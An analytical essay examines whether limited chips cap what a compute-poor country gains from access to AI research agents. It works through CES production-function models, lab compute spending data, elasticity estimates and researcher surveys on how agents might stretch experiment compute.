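# Does scarce compute limit what a country or lab gains from access to AI research agents?

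## What AI research consumes, and what model access supplies

AI research agents are AI systems that do part of a researcher's job. They write code, run and monitor experiments, and report the results. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic build the strongest agents and use them to develop their next models faster. Labs and governments elsewhere would like to use them too. Under an access-for-restraint agreement, a provider (the company or country that runs the frontier models) could grant them access on condition that they limit their own AI development. What the provider gives away in such an agreement depends on how AI research works, especially how much computing power it needs in addition to thinking.

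A country with a tenth of a frontier lab's chips could do real AI research. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025 at about 1.74 million H100-equivalents (the output of that many Nvidia H100 chips), with a 90% confidence interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million. A tenth of that is about 174,000, which is more than OpenAI had at the end of 2023 (103,000) but less than half of what it had a year later (386,000). The country would still be a compute-poor recipient, with a compute gap (the ratio of the provider's computing power to its own) of ten.

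The lab now offers the country its research agents, but no chips, if the country accepts limits on its own AI development. If the shortage of chips keeps the country's AI research from gaining much, the lab can be generous with its models. But if the research would gain a great deal even without more chips, the offer speeds up the development that the agreement is meant to limit.

### The four uses of compute

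A lab uses experiment compute for trial runs that test research ideas, and training compute for the final run that produces a named model. Inference compute runs existing models. Some of it runs research agents for the lab's own staff, and the rest serves customers.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) make similar distinctions in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which models how AI speeds up its own development. Experiment compute and inference compute both go into improving algorithms, and better algorithms combined with training compute produce a more capable AI model. They measure algorithms by algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. By one simple measure, the training compute needed to predict text as well as the 2019 language model GPT-2, algorithms improved 700-fold between 2019 and 2026. Such gains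 are a large part of what labs hope to get from their experiments.

The uses of compute overlap somewhat. Generating synthetic training data means running a model, yet it belongs to the research budget. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own trial and error, also consists largely of running the model. Chips can also move between uses, so running agents on a chip takes up time that could go to experiments. Anthropic's stock-market filing describes its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads".

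### One idea, from hunch to large run

Suppose a researcher suspects that a language model could store a more compact record of the text it has already read, which would let it use less memory without performing worse. At this stage, the idea requires cognitive labor (the thinking and coding that goes into research, whether done by people or agents) but almost no compute. Someone has to know the literature, understand why earlier attempts failed and decide what would count as success. Agents can help with all of this, and they can also generate such ideas in large numbers.

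Next, somebody writes the change into the training code and trains a few small models with and without it. Each run uses little compute, but one idea can easily require fifty runs, because the compact record can have many sizes, the best size may depend on other settings, and chance differences between runs can hide a small effect. Good thinking saves the most compute at this stage, because somebody with research taste, the skill of choosing problems, designing experiments and interpreting their results, can tell which of the fifty runs to skip.

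Researchers test the ideas that survive small trials at larger scale, because small trials can mislead. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that some innovations, including the Transformer (the design behind today's language models), save proportionally more compute the larger the training run. Such a change may look unremarkable in a small model, while another may look promising there but help less at larger scale. Reasoning can narrow down which ideas deserve a larger trial, but a lab still has to run the trial. Air Street Press' *Turning compute into intelligence*, on Anthropic's Science of Scaling team, presents this work as a discipline for reducing uncertainty before the lab commits the compute.

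If the idea holds up, it goes into the final training run along with many others. For GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in early 2025, Epoch AI assumes a cluster of 40,000 to 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days. A run like that would occupy between a quarter and more than half of the country's chips for three to five months. The run also takes some thinking, since somebody must notice and fix crashes, but more thinking can't replace the chips.

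Agents help more with some steps of AI research than with others. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that agents working on their own succeeded at 79% of tasks in monitoring training runs, 35% in launching them, and 25% in writing code for the systems that run finished models. These are the company's own estimates, and they are changing quickly. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the success rate rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October.

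### How labs spend their compute

Most R&D compute spending goes into the stages before the final training run. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, and that only about $500 million of it paid for the final training runs of released models. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, checked whether OpenAI was a special case by looking at two much smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai. Both disclosed their R&D compute spending when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, and most of their models are public, so outsiders can estimate the cost of the final runs.

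| Company | Period | R&D compute spending | Final training runs | Rest of R&D compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | about $5 billion | 9.6% | 90.4% |
| MiniMax | Oct 2024 – Sept 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | 77.4% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 – June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | 87.7% |

The last column includes synthetic data, basic research and models that were never released, as well as experiments. The OpenAI row is based on documents that the company showed investors in September 2024, with a projection for the final quarter, and on Epoch AI's guess that OpenAI spread its research compute costs over two years. In the MiniMax row, the share for final runs drops to 12.2% if the Hailuo video models are excluded.

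The shares measure spending. Experiments keep chips less busy than final runs do, because chips sit idle between runs, while people debug and after jobs fail. Experiments therefore probably account for a smaller share of computation than of spending. A country with few chips could use agents to recover some of this idle time. For example, an agent that finds a bug overnight puts the same hardware back to work hours earlier.

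I would put more weight on the pattern than on any single row.

MiniMax spent about a thirty-fifth of what OpenAI did, and Z.ai about a twenty-third, yet both spent most of the money on things other than final runs. MiniMax's higher share for final runs fits the expectation that a lagging lab would copy what already works and skip the trials, but Z.ai's share doesn't, and Denain and Wu draw no firm conclusion from three companies. Still, our country should not count on putting its whole tenth into training runs.

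The share of compute that goes to serving customers varies widely. OpenAI spent $1.8 billion on inference in 2024, compared with $5 billion on R&D, and by 2025 its compute was split roughly evenly between the two. Anthropic spent at most 27% of its $8.95 billion compute bill for the first half of 2026 on serving customers and at least 66% on training, research and internal use, according to estimates in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026).

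"Internal use" includes the research agents. Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* reports, from an amended filing, that the value of Anthropic's internal Claude usage at customer prices passed the company's monthly personnel costs, excluding stock awards, in April 2026 and grew more than 250-fold between January and September. At OpenAI, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October, and the researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000 worth. List prices overstate the hardware used, since Anthropic kept an estimated 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after serving costs. It is hard to tell how much hardware the agents use, because Tom's Hardware's breakdown combines them with training and research. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) treats internal inference as a separate category, which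 would settle the question if labs published the figures.

### What the country would receive

A country with access to hosted research agents, which run on the provider's hardware, receives both cognitive labor and the inference compute behind it. If a thousand of its researchers used agents as heavily as the median OpenAI researcher, their usage would be worth $2.4 million a day at list prices, or $600 million over 250 working days. That is more than four times MiniMax's R&D compute bill for a year. If the deal also covers ordinary use by the public, the country can move chips from serving customers to research.

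Access to AI research agents provides no compute for experiments or training. The agents can quickly produce a thousand hypotheses about compact memory, along with code, but the experiments must still wait for time on the same 174,000 chips.

Whether scarce compute limits the gain from AI research agents depends on how well the agents' work can replace compute. Economists call two inputs substitutes if more of one readily makes up for less of the other, and complements if each is of little use without the other. For a taxi firm, two makes of car are substitutes, while cars and drivers are complements. A firm with one car gains from a second driver, who can take the night shift, and perhaps from a third. By then the car is always in use, so a fourth driver adds nothing. But the firm can still earn more from its one car by hiring drivers who know where the passengers are at each hour.

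AI research agents need compute to run experiments. Cunningham and colleagues argue that if model capabilities and experiment compute are strong complements, a shortage of experiment compute could hold back progress however good the models become. With a fixed amount of compute, how soon extra agents stop adding much depends on the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily one input replaces another, which economists include in a formula called the CES function. How much more a better agent can achieve with the same compute is a separate question, and much of the disagreement is about that.

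OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question. The median respondent would give up 30% of their team's compute to keep frontier coding agents for three months or, in a separate question, 40% of its headcount. On a naive reading, 70% of the compute with agents is as good as 100% without them, so agents are worth a factor of about 1.4 in compute, and the country's tenth would become the equivalent of a seventh. But these are stated preferences from people with a great many chips. The survey doesn't show whether a team with few chips would find agents less useful, because it can't test what they propose, or more useful, because a wasted run would use up a larger share of its compute.

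### Faster than before, or closer to the provider

"Gain" can mean absolute or relative uplift. Absolute uplift is how much faster the recipient's research moves than it would without access. Relative uplift is how much the recipient narrows the gap with the provider, which also has agents.

Suppose agents double the speed of the provider's research, and the country has none. If access then doubles the country's speed too, its absolute uplift is two, and it is no longer at a disadvantage for lack of agents. It still has fewer chips, though. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* makes the general point that a trick that benefits both sides equally leaves a tenfold compute gap tenfold. Now suppose the same agents speed up the country's research by a factor of only 1.3, because it has so few chips to test ideas on. It moves faster than before, but it is further behind the provider than it would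 be if nobody had agents.

Whether relative or absolute uplift matters more depends on what the provider fears. A government that wants to stay ahead of a rival will look at relative uplift. If the provider worries that the recipient will build a particular dangerous capability, absolute uplift matters more, because the danger begins when the recipient has that capability, regardless of what the provider has built by then.

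There are three main views of the country's prospects. The first is that scarce compute caps the gain, because past a certain point more thinking adds little without more experiments. The second is that agents make scarce compute go further, because they choose and run experiments better than people do. The third is that access speeds up the recipient but also speeds up the provider, so the compute gap decides who is ahead.

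## The view that scarce compute caps the gain

If agents propose trial runs faster than the country's cluster can carry them out, the runs pile up in a queue. Doubling the number of agents would lengthen the queue, but the cluster would still finish the same number of runs each month.

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) sets out the sceptic's case before arguing against it. On this view, agents can help a lab use its compute better up to a point, after which adding more hardly helps. The faster pace wouldn't last either, because researchers pick the easy ideas first and later ones take more experiments. A lab with fixed compute would therefore slow down even if it planned every run perfectly.

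Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* presents a version of this view. It argues against a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems improve their own algorithms, so that more of them can run on the same chips and improve the algorithms further. Epoch AI thinks this would last only until the lab ran short of compute for experiments and needed more chips. A recipient that can't get more chips would face the same limit.

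Among the software fields that Epoch AI has compared, AI has had the fastest growth in experiment compute and the fastest progress, both about three- to fourfold a year. This suggests that experiments matter, but Epoch AI concedes that it doesn't show whether experiments complement researchers' effort or could replace it. Epoch AI also notes that scientists have already automated much of their programming and some of their laboratory work without an explosion of progress. But code libraries and early coding assistants did far less of a researcher's job than agents do now, so this history is weak evidence about agents.

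The history of algorithmic advances gives this view better support. A University of Chicago team, writing for Epoch AI, reviewed past advances and found that researchers had needed large amounts of compute to develop and validate the biggest ones. If the next big advance is similar, a country with few chips could have the right idea among those waiting to be tested and never learn that it works.

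### The ceiling in the CES function

The CES function shows how much the queue matters. It combines two inputs into one output:

F = [γK^ρ + (1−γ)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here K is experiment compute, L is cognitive labor and F is the pace of research. The weight on compute, γ, is between 0 and 1, and ρ determines the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1−ρ). If ρ is negative, σ is below 1 and the inputs are complements. If ρ is 0, σ is 1 and the formula becomes K^γ · L^(1−γ), the Cobb–Douglas form.

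A negative ρ puts a ceiling on F. Raising L to the power −0.4, for example, means dividing 1 by L^0.4. As L grows, this term shrinks towards zero, and only the compute term remains:

F → [γK^ρ]^(1/ρ) = γ^(1/ρ) · K

L no longer appears in the formula, so the lab's pace can't exceed a fixed multiple of its compute, however much labor it adds. If ρ is zero or positive, there is no such ceiling, and enough labor can make up for any shortage of compute.

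The three labs in this example are invented, and the other numbers are arithmetic with γ = 0.5 and ρ = −0.4, which corresponds to a σ of about 0.7. The large lab has one unit of compute and one unit of labor. The crowded lab has as many researchers but a tenth of the compute, and the small lab has a tenth of both.

| Lab | Compute | Labor | Pace at the start | Gain from 10x labor | Gain from 100x labor | Gain from unlimited labor |
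|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2.4x | 3.9x | 5.7x |
| Crowded | 0.1 | 1 | 0.24 | 1.6x | 2.0x | 2.3x |
| Small | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 2.4x | 3.9x | 5.7x |

The small lab gains exactly as much as the large one, although it has only a tenth of the chips. The research uplift therefore depends on how much compute the recipient has per human researcher, and scarce compute doesn't cap it by itself. The crowded lab gains least because its researchers were waiting for chips even before it had the agents.

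With unlimited agents, the crowded lab and the small lab have the same maximum pace, 0.57, because they have the same compute and the number of researchers they started with no longer matters. That is a little over half the pace of the large lab without any agents. On these numbers, a country given unlimited agents by a provider would still do research more slowly than the provider did before agents existed.

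But this reassuring result depends heavily on the value of ρ, which Epoch AI says nobody has estimated well for AI research. If ρ is −0.2 (a σ of about 0.83), the large lab's maximum gain rises from 5.7x to 32x and the crowded lab's from 2.3x to 11.5x. Unlimited labor would then take the crowded lab to a pace of 3.2, more than three times that of the large lab without agents.

The exact value of ρ matters less if the increase in labor is modest. Ten times the labor gives the large lab 2.4x at ρ = −0.4, 2.8x at ρ = −0.2 and 3.2x at ρ = 0. The differences are larger for the crowded lab (1.6x, 2.2x and 3.2x at the same values), so ρ matters more for countries short of chips, which are the most likely to be involved in an access-for-restraint agreement.

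### What a lab's budget reveals

A provider could estimate the gain from a small increase in labor without knowing σ. Cunningham and colleagues use a rule from economics that a 1% increase in labor raises research output by 1% times labor's share of the lab's spending. If a lab spends 30% of its research budget on labor, 1% more labor would produce about 0.3% more research.

The rule follows from cost minimization. Suppose a lab wants to reach a certain research output R as cheaply as possible, at a price p_L for labor and p_K for compute. If the last dollar spent on compute bought more research than the last dollar spent on labor, the lab could save money by shifting some of its budget to compute. At the cheapest mix, therefore, each price must be proportional to what one more unit of that input adds:

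p_L = μ · ∂R/∂L and p_K = μ · ∂R/∂K

with the same μ in both. Multiplying each price by its quantity gives the spending on that input. When labor's spending is divided by the total, μ cancels:

labor's share = L · ∂R/∂L ÷ (L · ∂R/∂L + K · ∂R/∂K)

If doubling both inputs doubles R, the expression in brackets equals R, by Euler's theorem. Labor's share is then (∂R/∂L) · (L/R), which is the percentage by which research rises for each 1% increase in labor. Cunningham and colleagues derive this for any number of inputs, so inference compute for agents can have its own share.

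They also cite a 2024 estimate that about a third of the cost of training models went to researchers' salaries. Taken at face value, that share implies that 10% more labor would have produced about 3% more research.

But the rule holds only for small changes, and access to agents could multiply a country's labor many times over. In the example's large lab, labor's share falls from 50% to 28% after a tenfold increase in labor and to 14% after a hundredfold increase, counting each input at the value of what it adds. Each further percent of labor therefore adds less research than the one before, and the lab approaches its ceiling. Under Cobb–Douglas, labor's share would stay at 50%, and a hundredfold increase in labor would make research ten times as fast.

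For a given ρ, the budget share also determines the ceiling. The CES function implies that the most a lab can gain from unlimited labor is its initial compute share raised to the power 1/ρ. With ρ = −0.4, a lab that spends half its budget on compute can gain at most 5.7x, one that spends two-thirds can gain 2.8x, and one that spends 90% can gain only 1.3x.

The rule assumes that a lab can buy as many chips as it wants at the market price, which a country under export controls can't do. Such a country would pay above the market price for extra chips, so its accounts understate what compute is worth to it. If compute were counted at that higher value, it would take up a larger share of the budget, and the ceiling would be lower than the one calculated from its accounts. Cunningham and colleagues also note that if a lab misjudges what its inputs contribute, its spending shows only what it believes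 they contribute.

### If compute were the only input

The view has an extreme form in which extra labor adds nothing at all. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assume that algorithms improve according to

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) · E^λ

where A is algorithmic efficiency, E is experiment compute, and β and λ are positive constants. A larger β means that ideas get harder to find more quickly. The formula contains no term for researchers or agents. Over time, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times the growth rate of E, so if experiment compute stopped growing, algorithmic progress would peter out. Hosted research agents would give the country no uplift, unless they freed some of its own chips for experiments.

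Whitfill and colleagues say they chose this assumption because they find it plausible that compute is the main bottleneck, and because it keeps the mathematics simple. They wanted to forecast the time horizon of AI agents. This is the length of software task, measured in human working time, that an agent completes half the time. They conclude that halving the growth of compute would halve the growth of the time horizon. They checked one part of the model on two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, and found that time horizons rose fairly steadily with training compute. That result is useful for the forecast, but it doesn't show whether labor matters in research.

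An appendix to the paper helps more with the country's question. In it, Whitfill and colleagues replace E with E^(1−α) · L^α, a Cobb–Douglas mix of compute (E) and human labor (L), and find that the forecast stays the same as long as both inputs grow at similar rates. The two have grown at roughly similar rates in recent years. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that staff at frontier labs grew two- to threefold a year and the world's stock of AI chips about 3.3-fold. A model without labor can therefore fit past data quite well even if labor mattered as much as compute.

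Access to agents would end that parallel growth, because the country's labor would jump while its supply of chips stayed the same. If α is 0.5, labor and experiment compute have equal weight, and a hundredfold increase in labor raises the combined research input tenfold. If compute is the only input, adding labor doesn't raise the research input at all. We can't tell which would happen from the compute-only model's success on past data.

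### Does the ceiling depend on where one starts?

The large lab's maximum gain of 5.7x comes from setting its compute and labor to 1 and giving them equal weight. In the online discussion of Forethought's note, a reader objected that one could do this for any lab at any time, with absurd results. Suppose a company had all the compute of a frontier lab but only one researcher, who thinks at a tenth of the normal speed. If his labor is set to 1, the formula implies that billions of brilliant colleagues could speed up the company's research by a factor of only about six, but real labs are already faster than he would be by much more than that.

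The reader also argued from history. Since 2012, when the image-recognition network AlexNet started the current boom, compute for AI experiments had grown by around eight orders of magnitude and labor by three or four. If compute and labor were poor substitutes, labor should have become a severe bottleneck. Labs should then have spent a shrinking share of their budgets on compute as it got cheaper, but that share had not shrunk.

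Tom Davidson, who wrote the note, replied that he based his starting point on what labs do today. They pay very high salaries, so more good researchers must be worth a lot to them, and their researchers keep asking for more compute. Neither input seems to be a hard bottleneck now, so equal weights are a reasonable guess. They would not be reasonable for the company with one slow researcher, where more compute would be worth almost nothing.

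I think Davidson is right about the one-man company. If the large lab's thousand researchers count as labor of 1, a company with one researcher has labor of 0.001. At ρ = −0.4, the formula then allows a gain of more than a thousandfold. The absurd result came from resetting the company's labor to 1. But the objection does show that the 5.7x figure depends on one lab's mix of people and chips, so a provider can't apply it to a recipient without knowing the recipient's mix.

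The historical argument was a stronger objection to the simple formula. Davidson called it compelling and said it moved him further towards values of ρ above −0.2. He thought the formula would hold up better if K were the number of near-frontier experiments a lab can run, such as those using 1% of the compute of its largest training run. That number has not risen sharply, because training runs have grown at least as fast as the supply of chips. Labs would then have to keep buying compute just to keep the number from falling, as they seem to do.

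Forethought's note also responds to this version. If near-frontier experiments had become scarcer over ten years and were a bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed, but it didn't. This argument assumes that the experiments did become scarcer. Another reader suggested that individual labs may have kept up the number of them by spending more, in which case there was no shortage to cause a slowdown.

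The definition of K matters a lot for a compute-poor recipient. Suppose a country has a tenth of the provider's compute. If K is raw compute, the country has a tenth of the provider's K. If K is the number of near-frontier experiments, the country can run as many as the provider, as long as it accepts a frontier of models trained with a tenth of the provider's compute. It would be short of experiments only if it tried to match the provider's largest models.

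### Where 0.7 comes from

Epoch AI took its example of an elasticity from *Micro Data and Macro Technology* (Oberfield and Raval, 2014), which estimated that the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor in US manufacturing had been stable at about 0.7 since 1970. Epoch AI wrote that this value was enough for a software-only singularity to fizzle out before efficiency had improved tenfold. Forethought couldn't tell how Epoch AI got the tenfold figure, and reconstructed it as the ceiling of about six that follows from ρ = −0.4.

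The method uses differences in local wages. Plants use more machinery per worker where workers cost more, and the size of that response measures how easily they can replace one with the other. At an elasticity of 0.7, wages that are 10% higher relative to the cost of capital go with about 7% more capital per worker. In the published version, Oberfield and Raval (2021) estimate an elasticity of roughly 0.3 to 0.5 for a single plant and 0.5 to 0.7 for the whole sector. The sector's elasticity is higher because plants that use less labor raise their prices less when wages go up, so customers also switch to their goods.

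The published elasticities imply a smaller gain for the country than the 0.7 that Epoch AI used. An elasticity of 0.5 would cut the large lab's maximum gain from 5.7x to 2x. A single lab resembles a plant more than a whole sector, since it can't gain from customers moving between firms. The plant-level range would limit its maximum gain to between 1.3x and 2x.

Estimates from factories may not apply to AI labs, but *R&D Capital and the Idea Production Function* (Growiec, McAdam and Mućk, 2023) gives an estimate closer to research. It used US data from 1968 to 2019, with patent applications as the measure of research output, and found an elasticity of 0.7 to 0.8 between R&D capital and R&D labor. The paper concludes that the problem is more that research equipment has become scarce than that ideas have become harder to find, which is close to the sceptics' argument about chips. If capital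 and labor have equal weights, an elasticity in this range implies a maximum gain of 5x to 16x.

Research in general looks somewhat like manufacturing, which gives the sceptics some support, but I wouldn't rely too heavily on the estimate. Growiec and colleagues had to construct their measure of capital by adding up past R&D investment and writing off 15% a year, and it covers everything from telescopes to office computers. They also used national time series, which can't identify the elasticity without assumptions about how technology changed. Oberfield and Raval used local wages partly for that reason. Whitfill and Wu (2025) attempted an estimate for AI labs themselves in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, but Cunningham and colleagues call it inconclusive.

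A more basic problem is that the data cover a much narrower range than the question does. According to Forethought, the ratio of labor to capital in such studies often varies by a factor of only about two. Agents could change it by a factor of a hundred or a thousand, and nobody has tested whether the elasticity stays constant over such a range.

The elasticity can also rise over time. A factory that suddenly gets more workers has to fit them around its existing machines, but over the years it can adopt methods that make better use of them. Oberfield and Raval find that allowing for such changes puts the elasticity somewhere between their main estimate and 1. Forethought adds that a lab full of fast agents might reorganize its research within days or weeks, favoring work that needs few chips, such as improving the software around a finished model. That would raise the ceiling on the gain,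 or remove it if σ reached 1. Forethought guesses that ρ lies between −0.2 and 0, partly because it finds it implausible that unlimited, brilliant labor would speed up AI research less than tenfold. A sceptic can reject that judgment, since it isn't based on a measurement.

I think Forethought's most serious objection is that Oberfield and Raval's wage comparisons capture the effect of having more workers per machine, but not the effect of having workers who are smarter or think faster. Better workers may help a factory run its machines a little more smoothly, but a lab whose agents know which five of fifty trial runs are worth doing could learn as much from its chips as another lab learns from ten times as many.

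## The view that agents make scarce compute go further

The queue for the country's cluster limits how many trial runs researchers can finish, but not how much they learn from each one. If agents skip uninformative runs and make the others smaller, the country gets more research out of the same 174,000 chips. On this view, good agents are most useful where chips are scarce.

### How agents could save experiment compute

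Agents can save compute by choosing better experiments before running any. For *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) had language models propose 288 changes to programs for eight machine-learning tasks from past competitions, then ran the changes and recorded the scores. Five models predicted each new score from the task, the code and the proposed change. Claude Opus 5.5 did best. It correctly predicted whether the score would rise or fall for 82% of the changes, and its predictions accounted for about half of the variation in outcomes (an R² of 0.49). Under a simple statistical model, the change it ranks highest delivers, on average, 70% of the best change's gain over the average change.

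A rough calculation with the same statistical model suggests that a lab with fifty ideas that runs only the one Opus 5.5 ranks highest can expect about as good a result as if it had run eleven at random and kept the best. With Kimi K3, the weakest of the five models, the equivalent is only about three random runs. The country could run Kimi K3 without anyone's permission because its weights are open, so the difference between the two models is closer to what access to Opus 5.5 would add than the full gain from using Opus 5.5.

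But researchers don't choose at random, and the test didn't compare the models with people. Half of the ideas came from prompts to make the score worse, so good and bad ideas were probably easier to tell apart than they would be among proposals that were all meant to improve it. Bansal and colleagues conclude that predictions can help a lab decide what to run first but can't replace the runs. The evidence on research ideas, which are closer to a lab's daily work, is older and weaker. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) found that off-the-shelf models did no better than chance at picking the better of two ideas. A purpose-built system reached 63.6% accuracy on 35 ideas that recruited researchers had tested.

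More thinking improved the predictions of the strongest models. Opus 5.5's R² rose from 0.35 at its lowest reasoning setting to 0.49 at its highest. With hosted research agents, this extra thinking would use the provider's chips, leaving the country's own chips free for experiments.

Agents can also test ideas on smaller models. Fortune (2026) describes how the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy let a coding agent experiment for two days with training a small language model. The agent ran 700 experiments and found 20 improvements, which together cut the training time of a larger but still fairly small model by 11%. Fewer than 3% of the runs led to an improvement, which is little evidence that the agent is unusually good at choosing experiments. The failures were tolerable because each run was small and no person had to set it up. The result doesn't show whether such findings hold for much larger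 models.

An agent can watch a run continuously and stop it once the result is clear. Suppose half of a lab's runs are failures, and an agent can recognize and stop them after a fifth of their planned length. The average run then uses 60% as much compute as before, so the lab can do two-thirds more runs on the same chips. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) lists early stopping among the likely savings but gives no measured example. OpenAI reports that its agents do well at monitoring training runs, but a success rate doesn't measure how much compute they save.

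Bugs waste compute less visibly, since a run with a subtle flaw can finish normally and give a misleading result. Karpathy's agent found several flaws in code that he had already tuned carefully. Schmid's *How Autoresearch will change Small Language Models adoption* reports that one part of the model lacked a scaling factor, which spread its attention too thinly over the text, and another lacked regularization, a standard guard against overfitting. Every earlier experiment on that code had these flaws. Schmid cautions that this was a small-scale example, not a controlled study.

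Faster low-level chip code, which determines how the hardware carries out each calculation, would speed up every run. If every run were 25% faster, the cluster would finish 25% more runs in the same time. The closest figure in Forethought's work is for a related technique, mixed-precision training, which uses less exact numbers where they are good enough. In *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), one researcher guessed that it could double speed. A country with unusual chips might gain more from better chip code than the provider would, because fewer people have tuned code for its hardware.

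Finally, agents can favor work that needs few experiments, such as fine-tuning, which gives a finished model some further training, and scaffolding, which is software around the model that lets it use tools or work in steps. Forethought cites an analysis in which single innovations of this kind often improved performance in a particular domain as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would, and occasionally as much as a hundredfold increase would.

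A lab can't multiply all these savings together. An agent that never launches a bad run saves nothing from the ability to stop bad runs early, and one that works on scaffolding gains little from faster training code.

### A multiplier on compute

The compute multiplier, m, is how many times less experiment compute one researcher needs than another to reach the same result. If the country's researchers need 2.3 chips for what agents can learn from one, m is 2.3, and the cluster does the work of one 2.3 times its size. In the CES function, mK therefore replaces K:

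F = [γ(mK)^ρ + (1−γ)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

If ρ is negative and L grows without limit, the labor term vanishes as before, but m stays:

F → γ^(1/ρ) · mK

A higher m raises a lab's ceiling in direct proportion, while extra labor only brings the lab closer to it. The table shows this for the large lab and the crowded lab from the earlier example, again with γ = 0.5 and ρ = −0.4. Both labs start with labor of 1, and the value of m is illustrative.

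| Lab | Compute | Gain from m = 2.3 | Gain from 10x labor | Gain from both | Maximum pace, m = 1 | Maximum pace, m = 2.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 1 | 1.47x | 2.4x | 4.3x | 5.7 | 13.0 |
| Crowded | 0.1 | 1.76x | 1.6x | 3.2x | 0.57 | 1.3 |

Without the multiplier m, even unlimited labor couldn't bring the crowded lab up to the large lab's original pace of 1. With m = 2.3, the crowded lab's maximum pace is 1.3, and any m above about 1.8 would put that maximum above 1.

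The crowded lab gains more than the large one from the multiplier but less from extra labor, because it is short of chips. If each input is valued by what it adds to research, compute initially accounts for 72% of the value of the crowded lab's inputs and 50% of the large lab's. Getting 1% more out of the chips therefore raises research by 0.72% in the crowded lab and 0.5% in the large one, while 1% more labor raises it by 0.28% and 0.5%. These differences depend on the inputs being complements. If ρ were 0, compute and labor would each have a 50% share in both labs, and each lab would gain 1.52x from the multiplier.

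The gain depends on compute per researcher. The small lab in the earlier example, with a tenth of the compute and a tenth of the labor, would gain 1.47x, just like the large lab. The crowded lab's advantage disappears if the large lab gets agents too. With ten times the labor, the large lab has as little compute relative to its labor as the crowded lab had at the start, so the multiplier speeds it up by 1.76x as well.

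A sceptic could object that choosing good experiments is part of a researcher's job, so L already includes it. The answer depends on whether m can keep rising. If more agents thinking for longer could always find a more informative experiment, m would grow with L and there would be no fixed ceiling. If there is a best experiment that no amount of thought can improve, m stops rising and the old argument applies again, but with a higher ceiling. Some limit is likely because results vary by chance between runs, and for a given amount of variation, a lab needs about four times as many runs to detect an effect half as large.

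### What five researchers expected

In March 2024, Forethought put a version of this question to five current or former employees of leading AI companies. It asked them to imagine that their company suddenly had 30 digital copies of each employee, each as skilled as the original and thinking 30 times as fast, which amounts to 900 times the cognitive labor. The copies ran on their own compute and took none from experiments, so the scenario fairly represents hosted research agents. Compute for experiments and training kept growing at its usual rate.

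Forethought summarizes the researchers' answers as AI progress going 2x to 20x faster. The table gives each researcher's estimates. The overall pace is calculated from the number of years each researcher thought a given amount of progress would take. Most figures are for the experimental part of a project, but those for better allocation are for the whole project.

| Researcher | No bugs | Better-designed experiments | Smaller experiments | Better allocation of people and chips | Overall pace |
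|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3x | 1.15x | 1.05x | 1.2x | 1.5–3x |
| 2 | 1.5–2x | less than for bugs | more than for bugs | about the same as for bugs | 3.3x |
| 3 | 2–5x | 2–4x | 10x | 10–100x | 20x |
| 4 | 2–5x | 2–5x | "massively" faster | little | 2.5–10x |
| 5 | 1.05x | 1.1–1.15x | 1.15–1.2x | 1.05x | 3–10x |

The researchers disagreed most about whether competent people leave much room for improvement. One thought that doing the job close to optimally "isn't that much better than what competent researchers already do", and one argued that noise in the data limits how well anyone can choose experiments. Another suspected that a few experiments produce most of the value, in which case better selection could matter a lot. Researcher 3's four lowest estimates multiply to 400x, but this researcher expected progress to be only 20x as fast, so either the savings overlap heavily or something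 else holds research back.

Most of them said the main constraint was how long experiments take to run. One said that tasks were already waiting for compute, so more labor wouldn't speed things up enormously. They expected the largest gains in small experiments, where writing the code often takes longer than running it. In large experiments, bugs waste less time because researchers usually find them in smaller trials first.

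These are guesses by five people Forethought found through its own contacts, and Forethought thinks they best represent researchers who expect fairly quick progress. The copies were also no smarter than the people they replaced, so the answers leave out the effect of better research taste. On the other hand, a country with a fixed supply of chips would probably gain less than a company whose compute kept growing.

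A separate survey suggests that scarce compute slows research less than it does in the example. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) reports that researchers interviewed for the AI 2027 forecast expected to progress 40% more slowly with a tenth of the compute, whereas the example's crowded lab, with a tenth of the large lab's compute, is 76% slower. But a researcher who loses compute inside a large company can still learn from colleagues' experiments, an advantage that a country with few chips lacks.

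### Davidson's arguments and the replies to them

Davidson's note for Forethought gives seven reasons to doubt that compute will be a hard bottleneck. Three of them concern weaknesses in the economic estimates of ρ. A sceptic can reply that the estimates could be wrong in either direction, and that chips may be harder to replace outside the range economists have studied. A lab that reorganizes around scarce chips also needs experiments to find out which new methods work. Davidson adds that unlimited agents could in principle do an experiment's arithmetic themselves, so labor can fully replace compute in the extreme case, though he accepts that nobody could do this in practice.

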